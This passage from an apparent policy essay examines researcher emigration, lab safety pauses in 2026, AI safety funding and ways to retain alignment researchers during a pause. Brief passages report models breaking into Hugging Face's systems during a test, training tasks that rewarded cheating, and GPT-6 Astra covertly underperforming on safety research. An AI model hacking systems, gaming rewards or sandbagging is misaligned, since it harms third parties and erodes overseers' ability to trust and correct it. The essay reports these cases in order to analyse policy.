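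Moral objections probably widen the gap. Many alignment researchers think that racing to build more capable AI is dangerous, and a pause would strengthen the stigma of joining a lab that was still racing. A few might still move abroad in the hope of making a foreign lab more careful. But American labs usually offer worried researchers a safety team, colleagues who share their concern and some chance of influencing the company, and a newcomer in Beijing could not count on any of these.

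The known returnees are weak evidence for this. Yao went to Tencent. Sheehan and Zhuang found ten people who had gone back to China. Two started companies, including Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, two took leading roles at large technology firms, and five became professors. No well-known alignment researcher seems to have left an American lab for a Chinese one. But capabilities researchers greatly outnumber alignment researchers, so we would expect most of the famous cases to come from capabilities even if both groups were equally willing to go.

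A proper test would start with everyone who wrote safety or capabilities papers at the American labs in one year, as Sheehan and Zhuang started with everyone in their 2019 sample, and check where they worked two or three years later. It would compare people of the same nationality, age and seniority, and record immigration status to separate those who chose to leave from those who had to. The June order could provide a small trial if someone compared Anthropic's foreign staff with its American staff, and both with their counterparts at OpenAI, over the following year.

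Even a good study might miss a modest difference between the departure rates of capabilities and alignment researchers. By a standard rule of thumb, distinguishing a 2 per cent rate from a 4 per cent one would take about 1,200 people in each group, which is more than the total number of alignment researchers at the frontier labs. If a pause drove 20 per cent of capabilities researchers abroad and only 5 per cent of alignment researchers, about 80 people in each group would be enough. Anyone planning such a study could list the people in both groups now, while they still have their old jobs and their names are easy to find.

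### If one country pauses, or several do

If the United States paused alone, Chinese labs would still be hiring, and a small minority of alignment researchers would probably join them. Suppose that American labs employ 300 alignment researchers and that 15 per cent of them, or 45, have Chinese degrees, the same share as for GPT-5. At the rate Sheehan and Zhuang found, four or five would move to China in six years. If a pause made such moves five times as common, about 22 would move. The same assumptions applied to 5,000 technical staff give 75 moves without a pause and 375 with one. These figures leave out people of other nationalities, and the fivefold increase is only a guess. On these figures, though, Belrose's brain drain could be large enough to help Chinese labs while taking few people out of alignment research.

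Some people might also work for a foreign lab without leaving home, as Belrose suggested. For an American in San Francisco, this would avoid the problems of housing, schools and visas, but not the language barrier or export controls, since emailing controlled technology abroad is also an export.

If only China paused, American labs would still be hiring, and they already attract more people than they lose. The Carnegie Endowment study puts the American net gain at 2,145 researchers in its sample, which is the number who work in the United States minus the number who took a first degree there. Chinese alignment researchers could find more safety jobs in San Francisco than at home, but American visa rules and Chinese limits on travel might keep most of them from taking one.

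If the United States and China paused together, nearly all the frontier jobs worth emigrating for would disappear. About a quarter of NeurIPS authors work in other countries, but a country outside the agreement would also need many advanced chips to build a frontier lab, and both powers would have reason to stop it from getting them. A Gulf state might be the most likely to try, since it could pay very high salaries and may already have the chips. It would mostly want capabilities researchers, and those who went might face prosecution if they returned home.

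Alignment researchers might still emigrate during a joint pause, mainly for safety jobs. A British institute with new funding could recruit from San Francisco, and an international body that enforced the agreement would need people who understood frontier models. A foreign researcher who had lost an American visa might find one of these jobs more easily than a job in the United States. The number who moved would depend on how many people these employers could hire.

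## Whether funded safety work could take in more people

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped part of their work for safety reasons and reassigned some of their staff. These interruptions are the only direct evidence of how lab employees spend their time when development slows. Most of the reassigned staff did security work.

### What staff did in the 2026 pauses

Anthropic reassigned people before it paused any training. In April its security team decided that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences, partly because well-resourced attackers would want to steal its new model, Mythos. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that about 150 product engineers then switched to security, reliability and privacy, while some researchers temporarily left pre-training and reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security. Product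 teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

Much of this was ordinary security engineering, which few people would call alignment research. Staff cut the number of accounts with standing access to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), blocked outgoing internet traffic from the computing clusters, and retired old systems.

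In a closer example that spring, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which its models train, for about a month. Some of the tasks rewarded cheating or were impossible to solve honestly, and the company had found that such defects caused a large share of its models' misbehaviour. The people who had built the tasks spent the freeze testing and repairing them, and the company took more than 10 per cent out of use until they were fixed. This helped alignment without requiring anyone to learn a new field.

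In August, OpenAI paused some training after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Staff used the time to isolate research systems from the internet, attack those systems to find weaknesses, and extend automated monitoring to more training runs. OpenAI also applied its alignment methods at more stages of training, but most of the changes it lists concern security and monitoring. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time the company had paused any development over safety.

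Some of the work stopped for longer. OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement learning run only on 28 August, and a few smaller experiments were still on hold in September, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company delayed GPT-6.1 Astra later that month because it "didn't quite meet the bar". But that delayed a release, so it probably made more work for safety staff and freed nobody from training models.

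The largest known transfer of researchers came in November, when Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company was moving more than 100 technical staff from pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference (running trained models) to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It had already moved dozens from the same teams indefinitely in recent months. The new transfer equals more than a quarter of the 373 safety staff Olson counted at four labs in March. Anthropic has not published how many of these people went to alignment. OpenAI says it has taken a similar step with its next flagship model, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*.

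One commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished pre-training one set of models and would now use its time and computing power for post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another thought that an employee would expose a fake pause. In any case, Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, so many of its capabilities researchers probably never stopped their work.

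### Who would pay in a long pause

These companies could easily afford to reassign people. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest stock market listing on record, completed less than two weeks before it announced the delay. At the company's average cost per employee of about $1.3 million a year, 100 people cost $15 million over six weeks, less than 0.02% of the amount raised. Its shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Investors may have liked the caution or expected the company to lose very little by waiting until January.

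A pause of several years would strain Anthropic's finances much more. If it paused alone, its customers would gradually move to rivals with newer models. If every lab paused, nobody's models would go out of date, so revenue might hold up better, and each lab would save the cost of training new ones. But the labs would have time to catch up with one another, which would push prices down, and investors who had paid for rapid growth would want their money used differently. Freedman, of the nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that market pressure would help determine how long the labs' safety efforts last.

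A lab that needed to save money would probably keep its security and monitoring staff, because it can't safely sell access to existing models without them. It would have less commercial reason to keep researchers who study how to control much more capable models, since it would not be building any. So the alignment researcher in San Francisco might keep their job through the first year of a pause but be among the first people the lab cut in the third year.

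Other funders could pay safety staff if the labs stopped. Employing all 373 in Olson's count would take about $485 million a year at Anthropic's average cost per person, or $112 million at $300,000 each, which is closer to what a nonprofit spends.

### Money outside the labs

Philanthropic funding for AI safety is growing very fast. Manifund, a nonprofit that runs an open platform for such grants, lists the main funders in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), with what they gave in 2025 and seem likely to give in 2026. Many of the figures are best guesses.

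| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | How it finds recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m | Mostly its own research, with some open calls |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | No application route for AI safety |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Its own research and occasional calls |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Mostly its own research |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100m | No unsolicited requests |
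| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Applications |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Applications |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m | No general applications |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Occasional calls |
| Four smaller funders | $7m | $33m | Mostly applications |
| Total | $566m | $1,852m | |

The totals overstate what alignment research receives. Some money appears twice because one funder gives to another. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, has allocated its $1 billion to catastrophic risks in general, and the OpenAI Foundation's programme includes defences against biological attack. The post *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* found that 86 per cent of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $34 million in 2025 went to AI. Still, half of the 2026 total would exceed the combined total of the 2025 list.

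Governments provide less money. The UK AI Security Institute says its budget is £66 million a year, and the American centre for testing advanced AI has far less. The British institute also runs the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million for outside researchers, but the fund's backers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

A pause that made researchers need this money might also shrink much of it. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is largely a stake in OpenAI. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who pay for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's latest round, were both early investors in Anthropic. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are also the main donors behind Coefficient Giving. If a pause halved the value of AI companies, the labs and several of the largest donors would become poorer at the same time. New donors could make up for this, but the July edition of the *AI Safety Funder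 Bulletin* found few, and all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time. Governments would be less exposed to a fall in the value of AI companies, and a government that had ordered the pause would have an obvious reason to pay.

### Getting the money to people

A displaced researcher couldn't simply apply for most of this funding, because the five largest funders, which expect to give 89 per cent of the 2026 total, mostly choose recipients themselves. They prefer organisations to individuals, and their grants can be very large. In 2026 Coefficient Giving announced $160 million for an organisation called Resolution and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control. Coefficient Giving's 232 listed grants in 2025 averaged about $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing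 Fund's 115 grants in 2026 averaged about $550,000.

Grants to individuals are much smaller and harder to get. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that accept correction, gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round. The average grant was about $16,500, roughly a month's pay at a salary of $200,000 a year. The Long-Term Future Fund used to make 100 to 200 grants a year, each of $5,000 to $200,000, but announced in August 2026 that it was closing. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, expects to give only $4 million this year.

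Most displaced researchers would therefore need an organisation to hire them. Some organisations are growing. The research nonprofit FAR.AI, for example, secured commitments of more than $30 million in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, which offers founders of new safety organisations from $200,000 to more than $200 million. A team that left a lab together could apply, since it would already have a leader and be used to working together. A single researcher who had never managed anyone would be a less likely founder.

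The funders are short of staff. Those on Manifund's list have about 140 people working on AI safety in total, so each person would have to distribute an average of $13 million in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation has publicly named three people on its AI resilience team, which would have to distribute most of $250 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round suffered delays and disputes with its evaluators when it roughly doubled in size. A sudden pause would bring these funders many more applications when they are already struggling with growth.

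Training programmes offer another way in, and their results are encouraging. The best known is MATS, which places newcomers with experienced researchers for about three months in Berkeley or London. MATS reports that around four-fifths of its alumni work in AI safety. But it turns away most applicants, and those it accepts have already decided to enter the field. It might work less well for a pre-training engineer who applied mainly because a pause had left them with nothing to do.

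### What 1,000 more researchers would cost

If safety organisations took in 1,000 researchers at $400,000 each, they would spend $400 million a year. The $400,000 could cover a salary of $220,000, $80,000 for benefits, office space and administration, and $100,000 for computing power. The table also includes a cheaper version, with lower salaries and little computing power, and one that matches Anthropic's average cost per employee. All three costs per head are illustrative.

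| Cost per researcher | Yearly cost of 1,000 | Compared with 2025 giving ($566m) | Compared with expected 2026 giving ($1,852m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | $250m | 44% | 14% |
| $400,000 | $400m | 71% | 22% |
| $1,300,000 | $1,300m | 230% | 70% |

In 2025 funders could not have covered even the middle figure, because existing organisations needed most of the money. Funding rises by about $1.29 billion between 2025 and 2026, enough to pay the 1,000 researchers $400,000 each three times over. Funders have already promised much of that increase to others, some of it for more than one year. Still, they could plausibly find the sum needed now, which they could not have done two years ago.

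Supervisors would be harder to find. Suppose one experienced researcher can supervise five others. The 1,000 newcomers would then need 200 supervisors. The field had about 600 technical people on the 2025 count. If a quarter of them can lead a project, those 150 supervisors have room for 750 people. The other 450 technical people already fill some of those places, so the field could take 300 newcomers in the first year.

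If a quarter of those 300 could lead projects a year later, the field would have 900 people, and its 225 supervisors could take on another 450. The last 250 of the 1,000 would get places at the start of the third year. On these assumptions the field grows by half each year, however much money it has. The whole safety workforce grew a little more slowly than that between 2022 and 2025, by about 40 per cent a year. If the field had 1,200 technical people in 2025, which is the upper estimate, it could take 600 in the first year and the rest in the second.

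The result depends largely on who the 1,000 are. Alignment researchers who lose jobs at frontier labs already know the subject, and many could supervise others. If 200 of the 1,000 were experienced enough to lead the other 800, there would be no shortage of supervisors. Capabilities researchers would know how to run large experiments but might need help choosing questions that matter for safety, so one supervisor might manage ten of them. New graduates would need the most attention. If displaced alignment researchers moved into finance, the field would lose supervisors as well as researchers, so keeping them would let it take in many more people from other fields.

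### Problems, models and computers

Even with enough supervisors, 1,000 people would need useful work to do. Alignment has plenty of open questions, but many are too vague to give to a newcomer. Someone has to turn "find out whether the model is deceiving us" into an experiment that could give a clear answer within a few months, and it takes an experienced researcher to do this well. Security work is easier to divide up. For example, a manager can ask an engineer to remove unnecessary access to a server, then check that they did it. This may explain why the labs put so many people on security in 2026.

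Researchers outside the labs also have limited access to the best models. They can use openly available models, but those are some months behind, and a company's paid service doesn't usually let them examine a model's internals or retrain it freely. The security measures of 2026 could restrict access further. Anthropic reduced the number of people and programs with access to systems that hold its model weights, which makes theft harder but would also make a lab more reluctant to let a visiting academic run experiments on the weights. If fear of theft or escaping models caused a pause, outsiders would have more time to study the labs' models, but the labs would be less willing to give them access.

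Alignment researchers inside the labs can lose access to models too. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI temporarily stopped research programs from running frontier models if they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then moved safety and alignment work to the new secure systems first, so those researchers regained access before many colleagues.

A pause that stopped large training runs would free a lot of computing power, though safety controls would use some of it. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. A nonprofit would still have to pay for the computing power it used. If 1,000 researchers each had $100,000 a year for computing, the total would be $100 million a year, about the cost of training one frontier model. That would support many small experiments but few at the scale of frontier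 labs' work.

### AI agents in place of lost staff

If funders couldn't recruit enough people, AI agents might do some of the work. The labs are already shifting work to AI. OpenAI expects its models to do most of its security work soon, including defending its systems against other models. According to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), the independent evaluator METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that most of the speed-up probably came from AI help with the research.

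OpenAI's own figure of 3.1 days of agent work for each day a typical researcher works gives an idea of how much labour agents could replace. At that rate, ten researchers and their agents do the equivalent of 41 days' work each day. If four researchers leave, the remaining six would each have to direct 5.8 days of agent work a day to match this output, nearly twice as much as before. Money and computers could probably supply the agents, but it is less clear that six people could check the results.

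Anthropic ran into this problem with its training environments, which by the spring of 2026 it was producing faster than it could vet. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to decide each case, and human review became the bottleneck. Reviewers fell behind and sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in training for longer.

Alignment researchers also have a particular reason to distrust help from AI models, because they would be using models to study whether models can be trusted. In November 2026 OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that GPT-6 Astra had covertly done worse work on coding tasks presented as safety research than on matched tasks presented as capabilities research. A researcher who left would take away some of the judgement needed to notice such underperformance.

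Agents could increase or reduce the number of safety jobs. A funder with $400 million might hire 1,000 people, or it might hire 300 and spend the rest on computing power. The smaller group would need fewer supervisors and would probably consist of experienced people, so displaced alignment researchers would do well and capabilities engineers who wanted to retrain would do badly. But agents also make it easier for newcomers to get experiments working without a supervisor's help, which could let each supervisor take on more people. In a pause, which effect was larger would depend partly on whether the rules still let researchers use the strongest agents.

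### Measures that could hold people in place

A bridge grant supports someone for a few months while they look for their next safety job. Supporting 500 people for six months at $100,000 each would cost $50 million, less than 3 per cent of expected giving in 2026. Like the small grants to Soviet scientists, bridge grants would probably help people with few alternatives most, such as junior researchers and theorists.

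The speed of funding would matter more than the amount. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving promised decisions on career transition grants within six weeks. A six-week wait would use up 42 of the 60 days that a researcher on an H-1B visa can stay in the United States after losing a job, and a grant to an individual wouldn't provide a visa sponsor. The programme has since moved to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes faster grants. Funders could avoid the wait by approving researchers before a pause and starting payments on the day they lost their jobs.

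Guaranteed posts would suit people whom a bridge grant can't retain. A lab, a government institute or a large nonprofit would promise named researchers a job if a pause began. The promise would cost almost nothing until then, and it would make team members less likely to take the first offer they got because they didn't know what their colleagues would do. A lab might run short of money in a long pause, so a government or an outside fund would have to back its promise. Employers also need some warning. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, said in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down. If the labs had rules for when a pause would start, safety employers could plan posts and find supervisors in advance.

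Retention pay is simpler, but much of it goes to people who would have stayed anyway. If 70 of 100 alignment researchers would stay through a year's pause without a bonus, and 85 would stay with a bonus of $100,000, the employer pays $8.5 million to keep 15 extra people, or about $567,000 for each. A lab might find that worth paying if it would otherwise lose the only three people who know how to run a certain test. A charity could get more by spending the money on new posts. Paying the bonus only at the end of the year, and only to people still doing safety work, would at least stop anyone from taking the money and leaving.

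Access to models could matter more than any of these to researchers who already have enough money. Amodei has promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to Anthropic and writes that the company has begun working with some. If the labs extended such access to alignment researchers at universities and nonprofits during a pause, people could leave a lab and still work with the models they wanted to study. The access would have to cover experiments such as retraining models, which an evaluator checking a company's safety practices may not be free to do. It would also have to be secure, perhaps with researchers working on the lab's computers under the same monitoring as its staff.

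Labs could also have their researchers examine one another's systems. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offers a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting independently supervised inspections between frontier labs, to look for security risks before models go into use. These inspections would give evaluators something new to test while their own lab had no new models. Competing companies would have to agree to them, and might do so more readily once they had stopped racing.
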